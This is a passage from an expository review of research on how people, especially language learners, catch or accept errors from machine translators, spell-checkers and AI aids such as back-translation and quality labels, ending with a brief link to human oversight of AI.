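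Beginners can know just enough to find an error convincing, as Tom might with *halb acht*. Someone who has learned that *chica* means "girl" will see *chicas* in the Spanish message and "girls" in the translation, and feel reassured. *Historia* looks like "history" and often means that. A visitor with no Spanish might recognise *historia* too, but would have no reason to expect *chicas* to mean "girls".

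The formula above can include this. Let m be the share of sentences on which a false belief leads the person to the wrong judgement. Then:

H = k + (1 − k − m)g

F = m + (1 − k − m)g

H − F = k − m

A person who knows nothing scores 0. A beginner who judges 10% of the sentences correctly from knowledge and 20% incorrectly from false beliefs scores −0.1. With further study, those percentages might change to 50% and 10%, for a score of 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they show how detection could get worse before it gets better. This would happen only on errors that agree with beginners' false beliefs, because even a little knowledge should help on most other errors.

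Nobody has shown such a dip. In the museum, visitors with some Spanish noticed fluency errors that visitors with none seemed to miss, so a little knowledge apparently helped with those. Both groups did badly on misleading errors, and Xiao and colleagues don't report whether one did worse than the other. They also pooled messages that should affect beginners differently. A better test would compare *chicas*, where a beginner's vocabulary supports the wrong translation, with *auditorio*, where it is evidence against the wrong translation. If partial knowledge misleads, visitors with some Spanish should do worse than visitors with none on *chicas* and better on *auditorio*.

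Partial knowledge could also make people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they are right. Among the museum visitors, confidence rose with proficiency in Spanish, yet those who knew some Spanish still fell for misleading translations. They may therefore have made the same mistakes as visitors who knew none, but with slightly more confidence. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the rise in confidence could have come from visitors who knew Spanish well and had good reason to be confident.

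None of these experiments checked what people knew about a particular word or ending before showing them the translation. A visitor who knew that *historia* can mean "story" might still have accepted "history" in the translation. In the results, that visitor would look the same as someone who had never learned the word.

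## Why users who know the language also accept bad advice

People may accept a bad suggestion because they don't know enough to reject it or because they don't use what they know. Researchers can separate these cases by giving people of known ability the same text with and without a tool. When a team at the University of Pittsburgh did this with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker, students with strong English accepted its false alarms about as often as weaker students did. The stronger students also missed errors that similar students found with the checker off.

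### One letter, with and without the checker

*Cognitive fit and an intelligent agent for a word processor* (Galletta, Everard and colleagues, 2003) reported the first stage, with 33 undergraduates. The full experiment added 32 graduate students, for a total of 65 people. They were not a group of language learners, though English may not have been everyone's first language. They edited a business letter in Word, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five errors that it missed, and five correct phrases that it flagged. The researchers used admissions-test scores to split the students into groups of higher and lower verbal ability.

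CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* gives an example from the letter, "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." Word treated the surname Bales as a plural and suggested "have" instead of "has". It did not flag "rolls", which should have been "roles".

| What the letter contained | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that Word flagged | The high-ability group did much better | Both groups improved, and the gap between them closed |
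| Correct phrases that Word flagged | The groups did about equally well | Both groups did far worse |
| Errors that Word missed | The high-ability group did much better | The high-ability group left about twice as many as with the checker off, and did no better than the low-ability group |

With the checker off, students had no reason to change the correct phrases, so leaving them alone took no skill. The checker's flags must have prompted most of the extra changes. Higher verbal ability did not significantly protect students from making these changes, but the study could have missed a modest benefit because only about 18 students in each ability group used the checker, with five such phrases each.

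The errors the checker did not mark are better evidence that people fail to use what they know. High-ability students with the checker off corrected many of these errors, so high-ability students with it on could presumably have done the same. Some of the errors were easy, such as "please fined attached".

The checker's overall effect is less clear. CBS News reported that turning it on raised the undergraduates' average number of errors from 5 to 16 in the stronger group and from 12.3 to 17 in the weaker one. Those totals cannot refer only to the 15 planted items, since two of them exceed 15. Galletta and colleagues, writing about what seem to be the same students, concluded that the checker generally improved performance. Half of Word's flags in this letter were wrong, which makes a checker look much worse than it is in normal use.

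*But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* reports an experiment with 64 college students. With a spell-checker, students made fewer spelling errors in their own stories, but no fewer errors with homophones, which are words that sound alike. Poor spellers were more likely than good ones to say that they put less effort into spelling when they had the checker. The Pittsburgh researchers thought their stronger students had behaved as if they were lazy, which might suggest the opposite pattern. But people may not notice that they are reading less carefully.

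### What a flag does to a competent reader

Tom grew up speaking English and would never write "Bales have". But when Word underlines "has" in his letter, he stops reading the sentence and looks for something wrong with that word. The suggestion gives him an answer before he has thought of his own, and people are drawn towards answers they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. While Tom is thinking about "has", he is also less likely to notice "rolls" five words later.

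If this is right, people should do better when they look for themselves before they see the tool's advice. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found this in a search task based on mammograms. People missed fewer cancers, without raising more false alarms, when the computer's prompts appeared only after they had searched the image. Letting people choose whether to see the prompts worked less well, because few used them.

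Users may also accept a flag to save effort. Checking every suggestion takes Tom time, but it changes the outcome only when the tool is wrong.

Effort may also explain why the high-ability students overlooked unmarked errors, since they could save time by reading only the parts Word had underlined. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) suggest a different explanation in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*. A good speller may notice a difficult word, hesitate, and then decide it must be right because the checker has not flagged it. A weaker speller would have missed the error anyway, so the missing flag makes no difference.

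This inference is often sensible. Suppose a writer thinks there is an even chance that a phrase is wrong. If the checker catches a share s of such errors and never flags correct text, the chance that the phrase is still wrong when the checker leaves it unmarked is:

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

In the student essays that Ranalli and Yamashita examined, Grammarly caught 86% of spelling errors but only 33% of preposition errors. So if a writer thinks there is a 50% chance that a word is wrong and Grammarly doesn't flag it, that estimate should fall to about 12% for a spelling but only to about 40% for a preposition. A writer who relaxes equally about both will be too confident about the prepositions. The errors that Word missed in the Pittsburgh letter were largely correctly spelled words in the wrong place, such as "rolls", and for errors of that kind the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a word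 was right.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people simply stop reading unmarked text, they should miss easy errors as well as hard ones. If they read it but take the missing flag as a sign that anything they are unsure about is correct, able users should get worse mainly at catching hard errors. Gadala and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers in which computer prompts made only the more able readers worse at finding difficult cancers, which supports their account. But a good speller would probably not be unsure about "please fined attached", so some of the Pittsburgh students had probably stopped checking unmarked text.

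Expertise helps people resist wrong advice in some fields, but experts can still make many errors when the advice is wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a mammography experiment in which accuracy was about 80% when the computer's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

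### How people judge a checker's reliability

The Pittsburgh study used a real checker, so the researchers could not vary how often it was right. *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, Zijlstra's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, reports five experiments with a fictional aid whose reliability Zijlstra could set. People decided which of two similar sentences was better, or whether a single sentence was correct. The aid offered advice and an estimate of how likely that advice was to be right.

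In part of this research, published in 2025, people's response bias varied with how reliable their aid was and how much they had trusted similar systems beforehand, but not with their prior belief in their own skill. Across the five experiments, trust mattered less than Zijlstra had expected, and belief in one's own skill seemed to matter more when the aid's advice was weak.

People with a more reliable aid were readier to accept its advice, even though nobody told them whether it was right. They may have relied on the aid's own estimates, or compared its advice with what they already believed. The second method works much less well for people with little knowledge. Suppose a user alone is right a share a of the time, the aid is right a share r of the time, and each question has two possible answers. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree this often:

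agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

With these invented figures, a competent user would see a large difference between a good aid and a poor one, while a weak user would see very little:

| | Aid right 95% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| User right 90% of the time | 86% agreement | 58% agreement |
| User right 60% of the time | 59% agreement | 52% agreement |

The independence assumption overstates learners' ability to catch errors. If a checker followed the same false rule about "to" as Mei, its mistakes would make it agree with her more often, and she would trust it more.

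Zijlstra's participants were also more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when they were right. But overall they were overconfident, at least when they rated their chance of success during the task. Their estimates afterwards of how many answers they had got right were more accurate. People with a more reliable aid were more confident when they accepted its advice than when they rejected it.

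A second result seems to contradict the idea that people trust aids blindly, because they used even a highly reliable aid less than they should have. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports the same pattern in research on automation in general. People depend on a tool more as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as the improvement warrants.

The same person can accept too many bad suggestions and reject too many good ones. Suppose a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 suggestions, and a user accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The user accepts 35 bad suggestions and rejects 95 good ones, making 130 wrong decisions. Accepting everything would have led to 50. Telling this user to be more sceptical could easily make the text worse, unless the user also became better at distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones.

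### Whether weaker users need more flags or fewer

A checker flags a word when the estimated chance of an error passes a threshold. Developers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the checker then misses more errors. Gadala and colleagues wanted to know whether the best threshold depends on the user.

They had 47 people, mostly students, edit four passages of about 650 words each within a time limit. English was the first language of 26 of them. A simulated spell-checker highlighted suspect words without suggesting replacements, and the researchers warned everyone that it made mistakes. Each person edited an easy and a difficult passage with each of two settings. In an easy passage, the settings worked as follows:

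| | Sensitive setting | Specific setting |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings flagged | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Correct words flagged | 9 | 3 |
| Total mistakes by the checker | 9 | 9 |

The checker made the same number of mistakes with either setting, but which setting helped more depended on the editor's ability and the difficulty of the passage. On the easy passages, the stronger editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the specific one. On the difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the choice of setting made almost no difference to the stronger editors.

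Neither showing weaker users more flags nor showing them fewer would be a good general rule. A weak speller needs more help finding errors but may also damage more correct words when the checker flags them, and which effect is larger depends on the text. The exact pattern needs confirming, because Gadala and colleagues measured editing ability by counting the errors that people left in these same passages, so the measure of ability overlapped with the result. When they used a separate dictation test, the best setting still depended on the combination of ability and passage difficulty, but the effect of ability on the easy passages alone was no longer statistically significant.

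The dictation test also produced a result much like the one from Pittsburgh. Knowing how to spell helped people find mistakes, but it didn't make them any better at leaving correct words alone. Over the four passages, the better spellers left an average of 23.0 of the 60 misspellings uncorrected, compared with 36.4 for the weaker spellers, but they turned almost as many correct words into errors (7.3, compared with 7.6).

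Letting users choose a setting themselves would not have solved the problem. The 35 people who preferred one of the two settings were not significantly more likely to prefer the one that had helped them, and more able people chose no better than others.

### When the tool is nearly always right

As tools improve, users meet fewer errors and have less reason to look for them. Suppose a checker makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 11% are wrong, and the user accepts 56% of the wrong ones, or about 62. These percentages are close to those for false alarms in the Criterion study. In an invented comparison, a better checker also makes 1,000 suggestions and only 1% are wrong, but the user has become less careful and accepts 80% of the wrong ones, or 8.

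| | Older checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 110 | 10 |
| Share of these accepted | 56% | 80% |
| Errors let through | about 62 | 8 |
| Chance of catching any one error | 44% | 20% |

As in the earlier example of a more fluent translator, the user misses a larger share of the errors but ends up with a better text. Even someone who accepted everything from the better checker would let through only ten errors. Each remaining error would have to do nearly eight times as much damage for the total harm to be as great as before.

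Becoming less careful may even be the best policy. If a share p of suggestions is right and both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad, signal detection theory gives the response bias that leads to the most right decisions:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The more often the tool is right, the more negative this value becomes. A user who follows it would accept these shares of the wrong suggestions:

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | User with d′ = 1 | User with d′ = 2 |
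|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 11% | 94% | 52% |
| 1% | over 99% | 90% |

Even the user with excellent judgement should accept nine in ten of the better checker's mistakes, because catching more would mean rejecting too many good suggestions. But if accepting a wrong suggestion is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the same user should accept only about 56% of the checker's mistakes.

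These calculations assume that people look at every suggestion, but they may not, because looking takes time. At ten seconds per suggestion, Tom spends about a minute and a half for each mistake he has a chance to catch with the older checker, and nearly 17 minutes with the better one.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a task that needs no special knowledge. People looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes on a cloudy background. A mock AI model drew a box around the shape it had supposedly identified as a T. The model was right for 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group, and the researchers told all participants that it could be wrong.

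The 208 people in this experiment made fewer mistakes overall when the model was more accurate, as in the invented example. But they were worse at rejecting its false alarms when it was right 95% of the time than 50% of the time. Any of them could have caught a false alarm by looking at the shape in the box. The result for the most accurate model is imprecise because each person saw only two of its false alarms.

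When the model missed a target T, people found it less than 70% of the time. A separate group without the model found about 74% of the targets, although Matzen and colleagues had selected that group less strictly. The pattern resembles the Pittsburgh students' trouble with unmarked errors, even though this task required no knowledge of spelling.

A follow-up with 587 people suggests that the two kinds of mistake have different causes. People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so many had probably not checked the box. On images with a missed target, people spent about as long whether or not they found the T, so those who didn't find it seem to have searched and failed.

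The follow-up also found an exception when two thirds of the model's mistakes were false alarms. People then caught more of the mistakes when the model was 90% accurate than when it was 70% accurate. Matzen and colleagues suggest that noticing these obvious mistakes kept people alert. Low error rates may do less harm to vigilance when the remaining errors are easy to see, which fluent mistranslations would not be.

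Trained professionals also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers made up about 1% of the cases they read, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

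Evans and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a shift in how readily the radiologists reported cancer. The radiologists did raise fewer false alarms in the clinic than in the laboratory (20% compared with 27%), but the difference was not significant. They may also have been less able to distinguish cases with cancer from those without, since d′ calculated from the published rates was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but 100 cases are too few to be sure. The setting may also have mattered, because the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study.

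Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, and *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* notes that the effect has persisted despite many attempts to reduce it. The radiologists could recognise most of the cancers when they expected to see them, but Mei would have accepted "I am used to work at night" however carefully she looked. More vigilance would help a learner only with errors she already knows how to recognise.

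Long use of a tool might also weaken users' own knowledge of the language. In Wei and Nishimoto's (2026) *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, 88 people typed 50 words they heard, could look at corrections, and then took the same test again. Among people who noticed and corrected few of their own errors, everyday users of spell-checkers averaged 7.74 errors in the second test, compared with 1.70 for non-users. Among people who noticed and corrected more, everyday use made little difference. This contrast between the groups was only just significant. The researchers also did not assign anyone to use a spell-checker, so the result may reflect that people who find spelling difficult use one more often.

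## Whether training and checking aids make up for missing knowledge

Learners who can't recognise an error even by reading carefully could study the kinds of mistake a tool makes, or use an aid that turns the problem into one they can judge. Both approaches have had some success. In the most informative experiment on aids, people who knew little or no Spanish became clearly better at telling safe Spanish translations from unsafe ones when a program translated the Spanish back into English, but they still accepted 38% of the unsafe ones.

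### Teaching people where the tool fails

In *Training in machine translation post-editing for foreign language students*, Zhang and Torres-Hostench (2022) taught Chinese speakers to find six kinds of mistake in Google Translate's Spanish. The students had upper-intermediate Spanish and were taking a master's course in translation in Spain. Sixteen took a first test, and eight of them then volunteered for ten hours of training, four in class and six at home. The volunteers practised spotting mistakes, then naming the type, then correcting them. The other eight had no training.

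A month after the first test, both groups took it again. The test had ten translated sentences, nine of them with one mistake each, and students could look things up online. They scored 0 for missing a mistake, 1 for only marking it, 2 for correcting it wrongly and 3 for correcting it properly.

| Type of mistake | Trained students | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 1.6 → 3.0 | 2.2 → 2.3 |
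| Official names | 1.2 → 3.0 | 1.6 → 1.8 |
| Prepositions | 0.3 → 2.8 | 0.4 → 1.4 |
| Word order | 0.3 → 2.3 | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| Formal style | 1.0 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Wrong meaning | 1.1 → 2.4 | 1.1 → 1.4 |

The table leaves out a second sentence with a wrong meaning, which almost nobody corrected and which the researchers later considered a bad example.

On average, the trained students went from three successful corrections to seven, and the untrained students from 4.4 to 4.9. The trained students made about 14 edits both times, so they improved by choosing better edits. The untrained students went from 11.5 edits to 16, and most of the extra ones were useless or harmful. Because the test had only one correct sentence, d′ can't be calculated reliably.

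The gains are probably larger than ordinary students would get. The trained students were volunteers, started with lower scores, and saw the same sentences twice. Zhang and Torres-Hostench also added an hour of preposition exercises because students had done so badly on prepositions in the first test.

The training taught students some Spanish and also where to look for errors. Correcting a preposition requires knowing Spanish, but for official names students were told to check every one and never trust the machine translation. They could find missing words by comparing the Spanish with the Chinese, which they read perfectly. Before the training, most of them had looked up grammar and prepositions online and then left the sentence alone because they doubted their own Spanish. Zhang and Torres-Hostench found it harder to teach students to catch wrong meanings, because such a mistake can depend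 on the whole sentence rather than on one kind of word. These are also the mistakes that fluent machine translation systems are most likely to leave.

Lessons about a tool's weaknesses can also help in ways that researchers fail to measure. After an earlier team taught people which exam questions GPT-3.5-turbo tended to get wrong, those people answered no more questions correctly with the model's help than before. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, point out that someone can recognise a question the model will probably get wrong and still not know the answer. They repeated the teaching with 20 people, but this time asked them whether they would use the model for each question. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures, and the average gain was large.

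The same thing could happen with a grammar checker. If Mei learns that her checker is unreliable on prepositions, she may stop trusting its advice about them but still not know which preposition is right. A study that counted the errors in her final letter would find no benefit, even though she would now know when to ask a friend.

The experiment had no untrained comparison group, and everyone answered the same questions before and after the teaching, so some of the gain may have come from practice. People also got worse at anticipating failures in four subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, the share they judged correctly fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied warnings meant for other questions. A learner who has heard that machine translators struggle with idioms could likewise start rejecting every colourful phrase.

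Lessons about a tool also go out of date. In a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five kinds that GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong at least a third of the time, but only one kind that GPT-4o got wrong that often. Google Translate changed its method between Zhang and Torres-Hostench's pilot study and their main one, and its mistakes changed too, though what the students learned about Spanish prepositions will stay useful for longer.

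Users might instead learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game played by 45 people, most of them proficient in English. Players heard French passages, saw a machine's English translation, and chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. A program then used the final English text to answer a question. Players earned up to 12 points for a right answer, minus a deduction for each sentence sent, and lost six for a wrong answer.

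Over 16 passages, players with intermediate or fluent French got better at sending only the sentences that needed it. Players with basic French became more cautious but not more accurate. They sent more sentences as the game went on, which protected them from wrong answers but used up their points. People seem to need some French to learn from a translator's mistakes in French. But Han and colleagues sorted players into groups partly by how well they rated translations, so weak judges of translations were more likely to be placed in the basic group.

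### Four aids and one wrong time

Checking aids are meant to help without teaching the user anything. Suppose Tom writes to his landlord, "I'll be home at half eight tonight", meaning 8.30. His translator returns "Ich bin heute Abend um halb acht zu Hause", in which "halb acht" means 7.30.

Back-translation shows Tom the German translated back into English. If the translator handles *halb acht* correctly this time, he sees "I'll be home at half past seven tonight" and knows that something is wrong. If it translates word for word, he sees "I'll be home at half eight tonight", exactly what he wrote. The second mistake reverses the first, so he gets no sign that the German is an hour off.

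Tom needs no German for this check, but he does have to decide which differences matter, because the return trip can also change wording harmlessly or add mistakes of its own. Let r be the share of bad translations that come back looking fine, and a the share of good ones that come back looking wrong. If he rejects every translation that comes back looking wrong, then:

H = 1 − a

F = r

d′ = z(1 − a) − z(r)

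With invented values of 10% for a and 30% for r, d′ is about 1.8, even for someone who knows no German.

A quality estimation score requires even less of the user. Developers train a program on translations that people have already rated, and it then predicts a rating from the original and the translation alone. Tom would see a number, or a phrase such as "meaning preserved". The translation might well score high here, because the German is natural and every English word has a counterpart. If the score were low, he wouldn't know why, and could only guess at a rewording or ask someone.

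Similar programs can highlight the words most likely to be wrong. If one highlights *halb acht* in the German, Tom will recognise "half" and "eight" and may decide the program is mistaken. Highlighting "half eight" in his own English would be more useful, because he could change it to "8.30 pm" without understanding the problem.

The fourth aid is a table of questions and answers. A language model reads Tom's English message and writes questions about it, such as "When will Tom be home?" It answers each question twice, once from the original message and once from the back-translation, and the table puts the answers side by side. "Half eight" next to "half past seven" is hard to overlook. But if the back-translation has restored "half eight", the two answers agree and the table doesn't show the error either. The error is also missing from the table if the model asks where Tom will be but not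 when.

### Better judgement or a different level of caution?

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, tested three aids for users of machine translation: back-translations, highlights on English words that risked being mistranslated, and suggested paraphrases. The 52 participants, nearly all native English speakers, wrote queries for web forms, such as special requests to a hotel, and a program translated them into Czech or Estonian. Participants sometimes saw one or more of the aids. They could rephrase their English until they were satisfied, and then rated their confidence in the translation. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated the translations.

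Across 2,486 translations, back-translation raised users' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but made no significant difference to quality. The translations averaged 4.2 out of 5, so users had good reason to be confident and little room to improve the text. The added confidence therefore may not have been false reassurance. Confidence and quality had a correlation of only 0.14 across all conditions. Back-translation made users more willing to accept translations in general, but Zouhar and colleagues don't report the correlation separately for users with back-translation, so it is unclear whether the aid helped them tell which translations to trust.

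Users who reworded a sentence could not be sure of improving its translation. One had written "I teach my son English", and the Czech translation used the word for "Englishman" until the user added the word "language". Another changed "if my ID has expired" to "if my ID is out of date", which turned an acceptable Czech sentence into an ungrammatical one about an obsolete ID.

Back-translation had a different effect on American doctors. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese on 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions, each shown with Google Translate's Chinese version. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, first without an aid and then with one. The aid was a back-translation for 35 physicians and one of three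 quality labels for the other 30. The labels ranged from "consistent with the source" to a warning that significant parts were missing.

The researchers penalized confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. On this score, the physicians with labels improved from 11.2 to 19.6, while those with back-translations barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. Yet the back-translation group did better on the most dangerous errors. Bilingual physicians had judged the Chinese version of one antibiotic instruction highly risky. Of the physicians with back-translations, 94% refused to hand it over, compared with 53% of those with labels. For a garbled translation of an epilepsy diagnosis that could have been life-threatening, the figures were 97% and 80%.

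Compared with the label group, physicians who saw back-translations did better on bad translations and worse on good ones, so at least part of the difference was probably response bias, meaning a greater reluctance to accept any translation. Clumsy wording in the back-translations may have led them to reject good translations. That reluctance may be reasonable, since fetching an interpreter when the translation is adequate does less harm than giving a patient the wrong instructions for a drug, though the researchers weighted the two mistakes equally in their score.

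In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) published enough detail to separate discrimination from bias. They asked 72 people with fluent English and little or no Spanish to imagine sharing official Covid-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, first alone and then with one of four aids: highlights on the Spanish, a short explanation written by a language model, a back-translation, or a question table. Bilingual annotators had rated half of the translations safe to share and half in need of review.

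These figures follow from the published counts of decisions, with 18 people for each aid.

| Aid | Safe ones accepted | Unsafe ones accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 73% → 75% | 53% → 46% | 0.53 → 0.76 | −0.35 → −0.28 |
| Explanation | 73% → 69% | 47% → 32% | 0.68 → 0.97 | −0.27 → −0.01 |
| Back-translation | 69% → 81% | 49% → 38% | 0.52 → 1.19 | −0.25 → −0.29 |
| Question table | 78% → 85% | 46% → 31% | 0.86 → 1.53 | −0.33 → −0.27 |

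Back-translation and the question table each raised d′ by about 0.67 and hardly changed c. With these aids, people accepted more of the safe translations and fewer of the unsafe ones, so they judged better rather than just becoming more or less cautious. The explanations cut acceptance of unsafe translations by 15 percentage points, as much as the question table did, but people also rejected more of the safe ones.

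The group that used the question table had the best final results, but it was already ahead before it saw the table, and its d′ rose no more than that of the back-translation group. Ki and colleagues present the table as the most effective aid, though they found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. A question table takes much more computing to produce than a back-translation, so it would need a clearer advantage to be worth using.

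Some of the improvement may have come from looking at each translation twice, because no group took a second look without an aid. The gain with highlights is a rough upper limit for this effect. If the highlights were useless, as some participants thought, the second look alone raised d′ by about 0.2, and back-translation and the question table still raised it a good deal more.

### Whether the aids help people who know least

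The participants in that experiment rated their Spanish at 1.8 out of 5 on average, so back-translation can help people who know almost none of the language. Xiao and colleagues thought such people followed bad translations in the museum experiment because they had no way to assess them, and back-translation gives them one. The result is good evidence for the assistance view, because participants benefited without having to learn Spanish. Their d′ of 1.2 to 1.5 was at least as high as that of the upper-intermediate and advanced Korean students who corrected their own translated essays without an aid (about 1.0), though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

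But these users could all read the original perfectly. When Tom translates his landlord's letter, both the original and the back-translation are in German. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation would not suit people who read only the language of the translation, and that a question table would need a different design for them. The two best aids therefore mainly help people translating their own writing.

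A learner with partial knowledge might still benefit from a German back-translation. If *halb acht* in the letter becomes "half eight" in English and *halb neun* in the back-translation, Tom can see that *acht* has changed to *neun* even if he can't explain why. None of these experiments tested that use.

Han and colleagues tested aids for people who relied on a translation from a language they only partly knew. Some players in their game saw a transcript of the French speech, and others saw likely errors highlighted in the English translation. The groups were small, so only large differences between them are worth attention.

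| Average final score | Basic French | Intermediate French | Fluent French |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Highlights | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 |

The transcript helped the intermediate players most, perhaps because they could read French that they couldn't follow by ear. The basic players gained nothing from it, presumably because they couldn't read the French either. The fluent players did worse with it, and Han and colleagues suggest that they were reading the transcript instead of listening carefully.

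The highlights raised the share of questions answered correctly from 65% to 70% but lowered the average score from 46.9 to 38.5. Players tended to send off any sentence that contained a highlight, so they caught more errors but also wasted more requests. The highlights were the best aid if measured only by correct answers. A real tool's highlights would be worse, because the program that produced these had access to an accurate English version of each passage.

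Knowing the language of the original may not be enough if the text is difficult. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, compared 306 people's ratings of translations shown beside the original. Some translations were easy to read but lost content, and others kept more of it. People preferred the more faithful versions of simple stories, but there was no reliable difference for literary and philosophical prose.

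The participants gave one overall rating, so some may have noticed the missing content and still preferred the easier text. Others probably couldn't tell what was missing from a passage they had struggled to understand. If so, back-translation will work less well for a lease than for a note about when Tom will be home. Splitting the lease into questions might make the comparison manageable if the questions covered the important clauses. But in Ki and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote only two or three questions for each passage.

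### When the aid is wrong

Quality labels can miss translations that put patients at risk. In the hospital experiment, nine of the 28 translations posed a moderate or greater risk to patients. The program gave two of them its best label and only two its worst. It gave the best label to ten of the 15 adequate translations and four of the 13 inadequate ones. A physician who knew no Chinese and accepted only translations with the best label would have had a d′ of about 0.9. That is useful, but the physician would also have handed over two of the risky translations. The physicians nevertheless had more confidence in the labels (2.6 on a five-point scale) than in back-translation (1.6).

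The highlights that Zouhar and colleagues used were worse. The highlighting program's F1 score, which combines the share of bad words it found with the share of its highlights that were justified, ranged from 0.37 out of 1 for Estonian to 0.14 for the best Czech translator. Users who had only the highlights reported the lowest confidence of any group, 2.8 out of 5, and did not produce better translations. The low score on the best translator suggests that errors get harder to highlight as they become rarer.

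Wrong explanations are especially hard to resist for people who don't know the language, because they can't check the reasons. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, people given explanations changed a right decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for people given back-translations. After reading the explanations, they rejected 31 of the 131 safe translations they had correctly accepted on their own, compared with 10 of 125 with back-translation. One participant wrote of the explanations, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Yet participants rated explanations and back-translations equally helpful, at 4.4 out of 5.

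Back-translation has the opposite problem of making bad translations look good. People in that group had correctly rejected 91 unsafe translations, but they accepted 16 of them after seeing the English versions. Back-translations that hid the errors would have this effect, though Ki and colleagues don't describe the back-translations in those cases.

The experiment may also underestimate how often errors stay hidden. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into good Spanish translations, such as an altered or missing detail, and then used Google Translate to turn them into English. Because Google Translate hadn't made these errors, it was not particularly likely to reverse them. When the same system translates in both directions, it can apply the same false rule twice, as in Tom's message. He would do better to use a different system to translate back, though two systems trained on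 similar texts may make the same mistakes.

Users can also check a translation by finding out what the reader understood. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 people recorded spoken messages in English, such as a request at a pharmacy, and software translated them into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers answered questions about the translated messages, and a bilingual person marked their answers. The senders, who knew no Portuguese, rated how usable the translation was before and after seeing how well the reader had answered.

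The senders' ratings fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale among American native speakers of English, and by 0.4 among Hindi speakers, whose translations were worse. The ratings also became more spread out. A general loss of trust could explain the fall, but the wider spread and the larger drop for worse translations suggest that senders also got better at telling good translations from bad ones. Attanasio and colleagues report that the reader's share of correct answers predicted the senders' final ratings better than standard quality scores did, though this is less impressive because the senders had just seen those answers.

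A full version of this check needs someone bilingual to mark the answers. Tom can do a simpler version by asking his landlord to confirm the time in figures. If the reply contains "19.30", he will see that something has gone wrong, even if he still doesn't know what *halb acht* means.

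## Whether the findings carry over to other subjects and to AI oversight

People learning statistics also struggle to catch a chatbot's mistakes. In one study they had, on average, only about a 15% chance of reporting a planted error, even though they had a textbook and web search and could earn money for reports. AI safety researchers test oversight in much the same way, by giving people a model that knows more than they do and comparing their decisions with an expert's. But learners and overseers differ in several ways, and most of these differences suggest that overseeing advanced AI will be harder than the learner studies imply.

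### Planted errors in a statistics course

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 177 college students and adult learners in an online introduction to statistics. Participants worked through practice problems and could ask a chatbot any question. The researchers had programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topics. Participants could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and they could use a button under each answer to report a problem for a small bonus.

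Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university, gives the 15% figure and the effect on learning. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right.

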